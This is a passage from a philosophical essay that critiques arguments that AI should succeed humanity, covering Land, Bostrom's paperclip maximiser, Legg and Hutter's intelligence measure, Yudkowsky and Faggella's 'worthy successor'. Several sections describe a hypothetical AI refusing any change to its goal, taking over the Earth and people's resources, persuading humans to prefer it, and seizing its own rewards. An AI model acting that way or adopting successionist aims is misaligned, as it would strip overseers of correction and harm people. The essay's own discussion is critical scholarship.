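Only this prediction keeps unfeeling machines from qualifying as worthy successors. If a civilisation of unfeeling machines would reach more free energy than any conscious one, a supporter who cares about consciousness would have to stop following the universe's supposed preference. A supporter who followed it anyway would be accepting a future that is good for nobody, and would need something like impersonal perfectionism to defend it.

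### Land's self-improving intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing inspired the original accelerationists, has a different argument for making intelligence the goal. He opposes the orthogonality thesis, which says, roughly, that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any ultimate aim. Land thinks the growth of intelligence is the only aim that doesn't undermine itself.

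Land begins with a point that his opponents accept. Almost any aim gives a mind reason to preserve itself, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and think creatively. People in the field call these Omohundro drives, after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and most see them as means to other ends. In a passage that Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land says that the drives are the only real purposes there are, because nature has never produced an ultimate value except by exaggerating something that was useful as a means. He thinks it is pointless to look for higher purposes outside nature.

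Land's second step is an argument about what he calls the will to think. He considers a case in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. If Gandhi refuses, Land says, he must trust something else more than intelligence to tell him what is right, but he can't defend that choice without thinking it through, which means relying on the intelligence he refuses to put first. *Book review: Xenosystems*, a LessWrong essay on a collection of Land's posts, summarises his view that rejecting the will to think is intentional stupidity, which would probably lose in a fight. The reviewer, who once worked on AI safety, thinks the argument defeats the less technical versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve the values humans already have.

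The argument shows that we should be willing to revise our values when we think harder about them. But needing intelligence to choose an aim doesn't make intelligence the aim. A woman who has lost her keys in the dark needs a torch to find them, but she wants the keys more than the torch. Gandhi also has options besides swallowing the pill or staying as he is, such as studying, arguing with people he respects and changing his mind a little at a time.

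The claim about nature confuses where an aim came from with what it is now. Parental love probably evolved because it helped genes to spread, but adoptive parents love their children without spreading their genes. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purposes, we are free to choose our own, and he would choose the health and happiness of human societies. That is a good reply, because the absence of higher purposes gives us no more reason to choose intelligence than happiness.

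Verdon takes less from Land than the shared name suggests. In a footnote to their 2022 text, Verdon and his co-author credit Land with treating capitalism as a form of intelligence, and their term for the process's end point, "technocapital singularity", also goes back to Land. But they argue from thermodynamics and markets, and don't use Land's claim that every rival to intelligence undermines itself. They also hope that consciousness will flourish, while Pollack describes Land as content to see human priorities, which Land calls "monkey business", abandoned. Xenogothic, writing as one of the older accelerationists, regards e/acc as a centrist version of the movement.

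Land can still predict that minds devoted to their own improvement will beat all others. Even if he is right, it would not follow that the winner is worth having. His own premises also make the prediction doubtful. If nearly every aim gives a mind reason to become more intelligent, a machine that wants to protect forests has as much reason to improve itself as a machine that wants only self-improvement. It might fall slightly behind if it spent resources on forests, but it could avoid this by waiting until it had won to protect them.

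## The paperclip maximiser and formal measures of intelligence and complexity

A machine could improve itself as relentlessly as Land wanted solely to make paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom thought a well-meaning team could cause this by making a mistake when designing the machine's goals.

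The paperclip maximiser is a good test case because it has most of the abilities that people admire in a possible successor, yet hardly anyone would call it a worthy one. To fill a galaxy with paperclips, it has to understand metals, stars and the people who want to switch it off, and invent ships and factories that no human has thought of.

| Criterion | Does the paperclip maximiser pass? |
|---|---|
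| Intelligence, as skill in reaching goals | Yes |
| Knowledge | Yes in physics, engineering and psychology; less clearly in subjects that don't help it make paperclips |
| Creativity | Yes for inventions; it would write poetry only if poetry got it more paperclips |
| Reach, or control of energy | Yes, on the scale of galaxies |
| Winning | Yes, once it has beaten everyone |
| Capacity to value | Barely, since it values one thing for its own sake |

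Very intelligent people usually have some curiosity and some concern for others, so we need reasons to think that a machine could be very intelligent without having either.

### Why a clever machine might want only paperclips

Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any aim. Land rejected this thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one most likely to win. A programmer could change one line so that it picks the move most likely to lose, and it would search just as well.

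Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about whether a paperclip maximiser is possible, not how likely it is. Bostrom did think it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal than one with human values. That is less obvious now that engineers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, from which the systems may pick up human concerns as well as knowledge.

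The second reason is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the idea behind the Omohundro drives, that minds with very different aims will seek many of the same means, such as knowledge and resources. This may be true even of machines with modest goals. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, if it had no better use for them.

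A machine would also have a reason to keep its goal, however silly that goal seems to us. Suppose it expects to make 10⁴⁰ paperclips if it keeps the goal, and only a few boxes of them if it learns to care about people instead. It will judge the change by its current goal, so it will refuse to change.

The abilities in the table are good evidence of a machine's power, but instrumental convergence makes them poor evidence of what it wants. Both a kind civilisation and the paperclip maximiser would study physics, protect themselves and settle other planets.

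The abilities might not even last. Bostrom notes that an agent may not value knowledge for its own sake, and may prefer to have less of it if keeping it takes too many resources. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Once the paperclip maximiser ran out of other matter to convert, it would have no more use for its knowledge, and could turn the computers that stored it into paperclips.

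### Would a sufficiently intelligent mind see what is good?

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. Some would say that the paperclip maximiser is impossible, because a mind that understood everything else would also understand that paperclips don't matter and people do. If they are right, we could trust a sufficiently intelligent successor without inspecting its goals.

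Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would act on them. A machine might plan perfectly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. He borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

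The realist can reply, using Bostrom's own work, that a machine hopeless at ethics would not be a superintelligence. In 2003 he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom", and said it would do ethics better than we do, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning.

I think this helps the realist less than it seems to. The paperclip maximiser could be excellent at ethics as an academic subject. It would have good reason to study what people consider right, since that would help it win their trust, and it might write the best book on justice anyone had ever read. The disagreement is about whether knowing that something is good must make a mind want it. Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Many philosophers disagree with him and think that someone who sincerely judges that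 she ought to help, but feels no inclination to, hasn't fully understood what she is saying. Human beings aren't much help in settling this, because nearly all of us start with some concern for others.

The realist can also define "intelligent" to require good aims, and so deny that anything with such a stupid goal is intelligent. This definition is legitimate, but under it we could not establish that a machine was intelligent just by watching it prove theorems or run an economy. We would also have to find out what it cared about.

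If the realist is right, though, and every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to want what is good, then intelligence would be a reliable sign of a worthy successor, just as it would be a reliable sign of consciousness in Alexander's lucky case. But such a mind might well conclude that it shouldn't replace us.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

So far "more intelligent" has meant something like "better at getting what it wants". The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this into mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summed them up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote the idea as a formula:

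Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent. It can be anything that takes in what has happened so far and chooses what to do next, whether a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It answers each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward, which is a number.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only use environments that never pay more than 1 in total.
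- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results over every environment a computer could describe, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Here is a version with only three environments. In the first, the agent gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The second is a playground slide, where the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. The third is chess. The complexities are invented and far too small, but they show how the sum works.

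| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.138 | 0.001 |

The generalist scores about 140 times as much as the chess machine, although it plays chess badly. Legg and Hutter wanted this result because they think a machine that can do only one thing isn't very intelligent.

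They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is using it. A more complicated formula also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the razor as a foundation for defining intelligence. Even if the razor is a good rule for guessing, it takes a further argument to show that success in simple worlds should count for more when we are choosing a successor that will inherit a complicated world.

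The ranking also depends on which computer we use to measure complexity, as Legg and Hutter admit. Switching computers changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to change which agent scores higher. On a computer designed so that a two-bit program describes chess, chess would have a weight of a quarter, and the chess machine in the table would score 0.25 and the generalist 0.16. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, provided the computer is simple, but they say that nobody has found an elegant solution. K also cannot be computed exactly, so in practice people would have to estimate the score by testing agents on a sample of environments.

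De Garis's claim that an artilect would have 10²⁴ times our ability looks strange on this scale. The weights add up to less than 1, so every score is less than 1. Suppose a 20-bit program describes an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Then every agent, including one that acts at random, scores at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and no mind could score more than about a million times as much as any other.

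### The highest score

An imaginary agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it shows what kind of behaviour scores highest under the formula.

AIXI's only goal is to maximise its reward, and the formula doesn't specify what the reward is for. If an engineer connected the reward to a device that counts paperclips, the most intelligent agent that the formula allows would be a paperclip maximiser. Legg and Hutter also note that an agent with complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare to taking drugs.

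A machine that already cared only about paperclips would score lower, since most of the environments in the sum reward other things. It would score highly only if it had reason to think earning those rewards would bring it more paperclips. So the measure gives higher scores to minds that will pursue whatever goal someone attaches to the reward. That is useful in a tool, but worrying in a civilisation that has nobody left to set its goals.

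Legg and Hutter expected people to object that their measure leaves out consciousness, emotion and creativity. They answered that these matter to the measure only if they affect performance. They said the same about understanding, and they didn't mind if an agent succeeds only by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table. This is reasonable, because they wanted to measure powerful and flexible machines and never proposed the formula as a test for humanity's successor. But anyone who uses it that way has to accept a high-scoring successor even if it feels nothing, understands nothing and has no goals of its own.

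### Noise and logical depth

Some people put their hopes in complexity instead. Brains and societies are complicated, as is nearly everything that we care about, so perhaps a more complex world is a better one. The best-known measure is the one Legg and Hutter used for environments. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Compare these two:

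`01010101010101010101010101010101`

`01101000111001011101100001001101`

We can describe the first string as "01 sixteen times". If it went on for a million digits, we would only have to change "sixteen" to "five hundred thousand". The second looks like the result of repeated coin tosses, and there seems to be no shorter way to describe it than to write it out. A million digits of the same kind would need a program about a million digits long.

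Almost no string can be printed by a program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but far fewer short programs, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. Random noise therefore has close to the highest complexity possible for its length. *Hamlet* has much lower complexity than the same number of random letters, because English spelling and grammar make it partly predictable.

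A galaxy of identical paperclips would score very low, since a short program could describe one of them and how they are stacked. But suppose the machine bent each paperclip in its own random way, and each shape took 100 bits to record. A million trillion of them, which would weigh less than Mars's smaller moon, would contain about 10²⁰ bits. All the books ever printed contain something like 10¹⁵, so by this measure the bent paperclips would be worth far more than all of literature.

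In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which avoids this result. It is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. Bennett included the slightly longer descriptions because a few extra bits sometimes make a program much faster. Both of the strings above are shallow, because the computer can quickly print the first by repeating two digits and the second by copying it out. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. Bennett also proved that no quick, simple process can turn a shallow string into a deep one, so depth is evidence of a long history. The genome of an oak tree is probably deep, because it contains the results of billions of years of trial and error.

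Depth is rightly low for both noise and repetition, and it is the best of these measures for someone who admires what evolution and culture have produced. But it measures how much computation it takes to produce something, and that computation can be pointless. A computer could play an enormous game of patience by fixed rules for a million years, with no shortcut to the end, and then record where the cards finished. That record would be very deep, but nobody would want to give up a planet for it.

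Depth is a property of the finished string, so an archive of everything a civilisation wrote would be about as deep after its last reader died as before. A successor that cared about depth could therefore do its work, store the results and switch itself off with little or no loss of depth.

### Yudkowsky on losing one value

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the problem extends beyond single measures. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality. We care about many things, and he believes losing even one of them could sometimes ruin everything else.

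His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of our values but never gets bored. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings we enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third mind makes real discoveries and has every human value except caring about experience, so nobody is there to enjoy what it finds. He isn't sure that this last mind is possible.

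Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. Boredom stops humans from wasting time on things that no longer teach us anything, but a mind with a fixed goal needs to explore only until it has found a good option. Suppose a machine has 100 activities to choose from and tries each of them ten times before settling on the best. Exploring takes 1,000 turns, which is a thousandth of its time if it has a million turns in all and a billionth if it has a trillion. The share of its time spent repeating the best activity therefore grows with the length of its future.

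Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share, and would consider that a success, so he isn't defending a future that looks human. But such a galaxy won't appear by itself if the minds in charge don't want it. We also can't leave the future to some higher standard, because we already hold any standard by which we would call a change an improvement.

The argument is persuasive for a single mind that has one goal and controls everything, but weaker for a world of many minds with different goals, where one mind's omission would do less harm and competition might favour those that kept looking for something better. It may also prove too much, because human beings disagree about morality, and if a small difference in values could make the future worthless, we should be nearly as afraid of leaving it to other people. A hedonist may also not agree that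 endless repetition is worthless, since each repeated moment would feel as good as the first.

Even so, most people would be dismayed to learn that the whole future was the same wonderful afternoon repeated. They'd be right to want whoever plans the future to have more than intelligence.

### Does a successionist have to maximise anything?

The 2026 LessWrong post on the ideology of successionism also complains that all such quantities have silly maxima. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for structureless noise, and entropy is highest for a thin cloud of gas. Maximising negative entropy gives a frozen universe where nothing moves. The writer advises people to stop choosing impressive scientific words as their deepest value. He suspects that "intelligence" escapes this objection only because we can't define it mathematically, and that a definition would reveal an equally silly maximum.

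We can check this against Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. AIXI would outperform any human scientist, so it isn't silly in the way that a cloud of gas is, but it would use its powers for absurd ends.

The post also contains a parable about a woman walking in a forest. A stranger offers to replace the forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones, and promises more of whatever she says she likes about it. The writer thinks she can refuse without first listing everything she loves, because a list would leave something out.

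Several readers were unconvinced. One wrote that a plastic forest would of course be worse, and described a better one, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, and no mosquitoes. He would like such a forest to exist somewhere, but not to replace every forest. He then applied this to people. Someone might come to know an AI that was compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and prefer to leave it as her descendant instead of having children. She would be using the ordinary judgement by which people admire one another, without maximising anything.

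This is a good reply to the charge that successionists must end up with gas or noise, but it doesn't justify a capability criterion, because a ranking can be wrong even if nobody takes it to its limit. If more complexity is better, then a page of random letters is better than a page of *Hamlet*. A successionist could avoid the limit by setting a threshold of intelligence, above which any extra would count for nothing. But the paperclip maximiser would pass any threshold that humans could. The reader's example avoids this problem because the AI is compassionate and the person choosing knows it well.

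The same reader objected to the post's remedy, which is that people may defend their place in the universe without proving that they deserve it. He asked why the AIs shouldn't claim everything on the same terms. A defender of humanity can answer that we are already here and the AIs would be taking what we have, but that answer is about who has a right to what and doesn't address whose future would be better.

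### Adding variety, consciousness or good aims

The obvious way to improve a capability criterion is to add whatever the paperclip maximiser lacks.

| Requirement added | What it excludes | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Identical paperclips | Paperclips that are all bent differently |
| Consciousness | Factories that feel nothing | One blissful moment, repeated for ever |
| Variety and consciousness | Both of those | A mind that enjoys inventing new cruelties |
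| Good aims | All of these | A kind civilisation that can't look after itself |

Variety is not enough by itself, because somebody has to decide which differences are interesting. Faggella also requires consciousness, which does more because it ensures that there is someone for whom the future could go well. But even if the machine in Bostrom's story felt satisfaction at every paperclip, the outcome would be hardly less horrible for the people it used as raw material.

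Only good aims prevent the collapse in every case, because a mind with good aims would also meet the other requirements. It would want conscious beings to exist and to have a variety of good experiences, and it wouldn't kill people for the metal in their bodies.

The result is no longer a capability criterion in the usual sense. One could call the capacity to value well an ability, but no test of reasoning, knowledge or power would detect it. Ability still matters somewhat in the last row of the table, since good intentions achieve little without it. But ability makes a mind with bad aims worse, and a weak paperclip maximiser would do little harm. Ranking candidates by ability therefore gives the right order only among those whose aims we already have reason to trust.

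## Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella requires two traits in a successor. It must be conscious, and it must be able to maintain itself and develop new abilities. Few current writers have said as much about what would make a successor worthy, and he has asked dozens of scientists and philosophers about it on his podcast, The Trajectory.

Faggella founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a market research firm, and has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders, according to Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. He calls his outlook axiological cosmism; "axiological" comes from the Greek word for worth. Like de Garis, he thinks humanity should care about more than its own survival, but he doesn't measure worth in bits per second.

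### What the definition asks

Faggella says the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so good that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" set the future course of life. The WIRED report *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (2025) quotes him, and the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted its opening.

Faggella's definition is about who decides, and it leaves open whether humans survive. Someone could want a worthy successor in this sense and also want eight billion people to live on under it, just as an airline passenger gladly prefers that the pilot fly the plane and still expects to get off at the other end. But passengers choose where they are going, and Faggella would give the successor that choice too. He told WIRED that his first symposium was about "posthuman transition" and not about AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Anyone who accepts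 the definition has to accept that the successor might decide humans should not survive.

Faggella has described a worthy successor in different ways. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him describing something that exceeds the whole of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". This is close to a pure capability criterion. If "subsequently" means that moral value follows from the other three, a paperclip maximiser that exceeded humanity in those three would also have more moral value. The "gladly prefer" version avoids this, since hardly anyone would gladly prefer to be ruled by a paperclip maximiser. At the San Francisco symposium in June 2025, Faggella added a third test by calling consciousness and autopoiesis essential. A candidate could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

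### The flame and the horseshoe crab

All three versions are based on an idea Faggella calls potentia. It includes every power a living thing uses to keep itself alive and reach what is good for it, from a shell or a claw to memory, language and love. He thinks life has been adding to these powers since it began, and that most of what is worth having is still undiscovered.

Faggella compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it. All species eventually die out, so he thinks we should care most that life itself continues. He told TechTarget that keeping life going would mean "a post-human intelligence that could go populate galaxies".

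The image makes replacement look natural, but a flame can pass to a second torch without the first going out. It also leaves out how the second torch gets lit. The forum essay *Why I am not a successionist* compares human evolution from chimpanzees (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them) with an imaginary history in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The flame burns as brightly in both histories, so anyone who thinks the chimpanzees lost something in the second cares about more than the flame.

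Faggella also compares creatures by what they can value. A horseshoe crab can find food, shelter and a mate. Humans can also enjoy music, mathematics and friendship, which Faggella calls higher goods. He expects some future AI to reach goods as far above ours as ours are above the crab's. He argues that if it would have been a tragedy for life to stop at the crab, we shouldn't want it to stop at us.

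This is de Garis's story about the bacteria with a more sympathetic animal. It has the same weakness, because horseshoe crabs are still here and our music did them no harm. They also aren't our ancestors, so they never passed us anything. Any lesson from the comparison about living beside superior minds is less encouraging. Drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of horseshoe crabs a year and drain some of their blood to test vaccines for bacterial toxins, though most of the crabs survive.

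The crab also does badly by Faggella's standard of higher goods, but very well by the "ability to survive" in his other definition. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 445 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000 years. We still rank ourselves above them, because we care more about what a life contains than about how long its kind has lasted.

### The debt to Spinoza

Faggella takes the word potentia from the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza. In the *Ethics*, Spinoza held that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being, and he called this striving *conatus*. For Spinoza, a thing's potentia is its power to act and to persist, and we feel joy as that power grows.

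Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, express this mathematically, using P(x, t), a system's viability in state x at time t, as its potentia. They define conatus as the condition that the expected rate of change of P never falls below zero. An ant colony can meet this condition by farming fungus or by raiding its neighbours. If a good harvest and a successful raid each add ten units of viability, the formula does not distinguish between them.

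The formula reconstructs Spinoza, not Faggella, but it shows why it's difficult to separate potentia from plain power. Faggella can answer that potentia includes many powers besides force. A virus that wiped out humanity would have very few of them, so it would fail his test although it passes Sutton's. This improves on "whoever wins", but it helps less against a capable conqueror. Suppose humanity has 200 distinct powers and a machine has 150, and the machine destroys us. Humanity had more potentia before the war, but anyone who compares only the survivors will rank the machine first. Someone who uses potentia as a criterion therefore has to apply it before the fight and count what the fight would destroy.

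Some of Spinoza's readers distinguish *potentia* from *potestas*, which is authority over others. According to e-flux's *Improbable Potentialities*, the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri and many after him contrast Spinoza's *potentia*, as the creative power of a people, with the established power of Thomas Hobbes's sovereign. Faggella could say that a worthy successor needs only *potentia* in this sense, the kind of power a choir has, and not the kind a prison governor has. But a machine able to do nearly everything would also be able to rule, and we couldn't tell from its *potentia* whether it would. Spinoza wrote that he understood virtue and power to be the same thing, although he also thought that people guided by reason want for others the good they want for themselves.

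Spinoza's philosophy fits poorly with succession in other ways too. He held that people neglect their own preservation only when something outside them has overcome them, so he would probably have thought that a humanity that gladly made way for a successor had been overcome. In the preface to Part IV of the *Ethics*, he also remarks that a horse is destroyed as much by turning into a man as by turning into an insect, meaning that a thing gains power only as the kind of thing it is. Faggella has to attribute to life as a whole the striving that Spinoza attributes to particular things, and it isn't obvious that life as a whole strives. He may be right to do this, but he would need his own argument for it.

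### One trait without the other

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term "autopoiesis", meaning self-making. Their standard example is a living cell, whose machinery produces the membrane that holds it together. Faggella uses the word more broadly, for a system's power to maintain itself and to develop new abilities and experiences. In the table, both traits have the meaning he gives them.

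| System | Conscious? | Autopoietic? |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that repair, improve and spread themselves but feel nothing | No | Yes |
| A contented mind that never learns anything new | Yes | No |
| A mind that keeps inventing new cruelties and enjoys them | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity | Yes | Yes |

Faggella's requirement of consciousness matters because it excludes the factories, the successor that most people fear. But a welfarist will wonder why he also excludes the contented mind, which might be much happier than any of us. He would presumably say that it will never give rise to another mind. That is a reason to want other minds as well, but not to think less of this one.

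The cruel mind meets both of Faggella's criteria, much as it met the earlier criterion of a wide capacity to value. Faggella hopes that new powers will bring higher goods, but a system that can develop new kinds of experience can also develop new kinds of misery, for itself or for others. Consciousness doesn't exclude misery either, since a civilisation in constant agony could be as conscious as a happy one.

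*Sapientism* (2025), an essay sympathetic to Faggella, seems to fill this gap without mentioning it. It summarises a worthy successor as one with higher capabilities, ethics and intentionality, and it bases moral worth partly on "ethical capacity", alongside agency, intelligence and creativity. Adding ethics would probably exclude the cruel mind, though that depends on whether the word means understanding moral reasons or acting on them. But the essay is about extending rights to artificial minds and living peacefully alongside them, which is very different from leaving them in charge.

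Humanity's place in the table matters most for Faggella's argument because we already have both traits. We are conscious, and we maintain ourselves and develop new abilities, as we did with writing and flight. The two traits therefore can't explain why anything should take over from us unless a successor has more of something than we do. If it has more potentia, consciousness is a minimum requirement and ability decides the ranking. If it has more consciousness, because its experience would be richer than ours, the argument returns to the problem of Nozick's utility monster, and we still need to know whether the richer experience is good.

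Consciousness is also much harder to check than the other trait. Engineers can see whether a system repairs itself and learns new skills, but no accepted test shows whether it feels anything, and a clever machine would have an obvious reason to claim that it did. A laboratory in a hurry would probably verify self-repair and learning and hope that the system was also conscious. The requirement would then reassure people about expansion without limiting it.

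The two traits may also be connected. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the current path, though more plausible if AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. If he is right, a data centre that writes superb novels would probably feel nothing, and a successor would have to be closer to being alive. Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, doesn't see why consciousness should need autopoiesis, and describes how engineers could build a minimally autopoietic AI. If he is right, autopoiesis in the biologists' sense would be fairly easy to add and would be very weak evidence of a machine's worth.

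Even a candidate that clearly has both traits when it takes over might later lose one, because a system that can change itself can also change whether it feels. If feeling used a lot of resources, a successor under pressure to grow might give it up, as the sea squirt gives up part of its brain. Faggella needs some assurance that a successor will stay conscious, which is harder to give the more freely the successor can change itself.

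### Whose preference counts?

The definition excludes monsters better than the two traits do, because it depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, and almost nobody would choose the cruel mind. But this means the standard varies with the judge. Faggella might gladly let a machine decide the future, while Brad Carson, who told the New York symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool, might not. The same machine would then be worthy by Faggella's judgment but not by Carson's.

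That does no harm if the definition is a prompt for reflection, and it is a good prompt because it makes people say what they would want from a better mind before anyone builds it. But it can't settle a decision that binds everybody, because "you" would have to mean someone in particular. If it means each of us, a single refusal would stop the handover. If it means a majority, then even with nine in ten in favour, 800 million people would be governed by a successor they didn't want.

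Preferences can also change for bad reasons. Someone who has just read a history of the twentieth century may gladly prefer almost anything to humanity. A persuasive machine might make millions of people prefer it, and the definition as it stands doesn't distinguish persuading people to prefer it from deserving their preference. We could require the judges to be calm and well informed, and to decide before the machine can influence them. That would bring the definition close to Lewis's theory of value, but Lewis left open whether everyone would be disposed to value the same things.

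People might gladly prefer that an AI control the path of life, then change their minds after handing over that control. A town can vote out a mayor who disappoints it, but these people may be unable to reverse the handover.

### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

In June 2025 about 100 guests met in a $30 million mansion above the Golden Gate Bridge to discuss the question. WIRED reported three talks. The writer Ginevra Davis doubted that anyone could translate human values into a machine, and proposed "cosmic alignment", in which AI should look for deeper values that we haven't found yet. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that if we build AI without understanding consciousness, we risk enslaving something that can suffer or trusting something that can't. He wanted to teach both people and machines to pursue the good, which he hoped science could one day define. Faggella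 closed with his two traits, citing Spinoza and Nietzsche.

Davis's proposal has the same problem as Bostrom's undiscovered goods, because we would need some way to tell a deeper value from one that is merely strange. Johnson's warning is stronger, and it is a reason not to rush, whatever one thinks of succession. If value comes from consciousness, a mistake about consciousness could mean that an apparent triumph was a disaster and nobody noticed.

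At least one open opponent, Carson, attended the second symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. "You're a brave man for entering this room!" Faggella told him, according to Vox.

These reports show that enough people take the idea seriously to fill a room twice, but not how many people in AI laboratories support it. Faggella advertised that researchers from the leading Western laboratories would attend in San Francisco, but he chose the guests, and not all of them came because they agreed with him. Carson went to disagree, and journalists went to report. Even if all 100 guests had worked at laboratories and supported the idea, they would have been a small fraction of the thousands of people those companies employ.

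There is a little evidence from outside the symposia. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun describes several motives she has found among people building frontier AI in San Francisco: belief in building humanity's worthy successor, genuine optimism for humanity, the conviction that technology can't be stopped, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". So the belief exists inside the industry, but nobody has measured how common it is. An anonymous survey could do this by asking separately whether people expect a succession, would welcome one, and are working towards one.

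### What Faggella's guests want

Faggella's podcast series on the worthy successor began in 2024 with an interview with Bostrom. The sixth episode, The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, was described in its notes as the last, but the series had reached its thirty-fourth episode by September 2026. Most of the best-known guests don't accept Faggella's criterion as it stands.

Bostrom's episode is titled "AGI That Saves Room for Us", so one thing he looks for in a greater mind is how it treats smaller ones. Neither consciousness nor autopoiesis guarantees that it will treat them well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wants an AI that "evolves our values without replacing them", in the words of Faggella's title for their episode. This is a test of inheritance, like Moravec's, and Aaronson's successor could be stranger than us as long as its concerns grew out of ours. The test would be hard to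 apply over a long period, since values can change a little at a time until none of the original ones are left.

In the notes to his episode with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy, Faggella says that Carlsmith's successor is a wiser civilisation, with AI tools that help people think more clearly and become truer to what is good. Humans could be part of that civilisation, or even all of it. Carlsmith rejects the idea of a single machine taking charge. His view is closer to Carson's than to Faggella's, though he puts more weight than Carson on our need to improve.

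David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* in 1995 and founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom three years later, offers a welfare criterion. Faggella reports that, in an episode from September 2026, Pearce argued that pleasure and pain reveal the world's own measure of what is bad, and that our overriding duty is to phase out the biology of suffering throughout the living world. He would replace that biology with "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss. Today, we learn to move away from a hot stove because a burn hurts. Pearce wants creatures that would move away without pain, because the stove would feel less wonderful than the rest of the kitchen.

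Suppose a machine could reach ten new kinds of good, but only by keeping one mind in permanent agony. Potentia seems to favour building it, while Pearce's criterion forbids it. In the episode's title, Faggella calls Pearce's vision negative utilitarian, meaning that it gives priority to reducing suffering. If nothing else counted, a dead planet would be as good as a planet of bliss, which is a problem for Pearce's criterion. His programme, though, keeps existing creatures and changes how they feel, and on that view humans could become their own successors.

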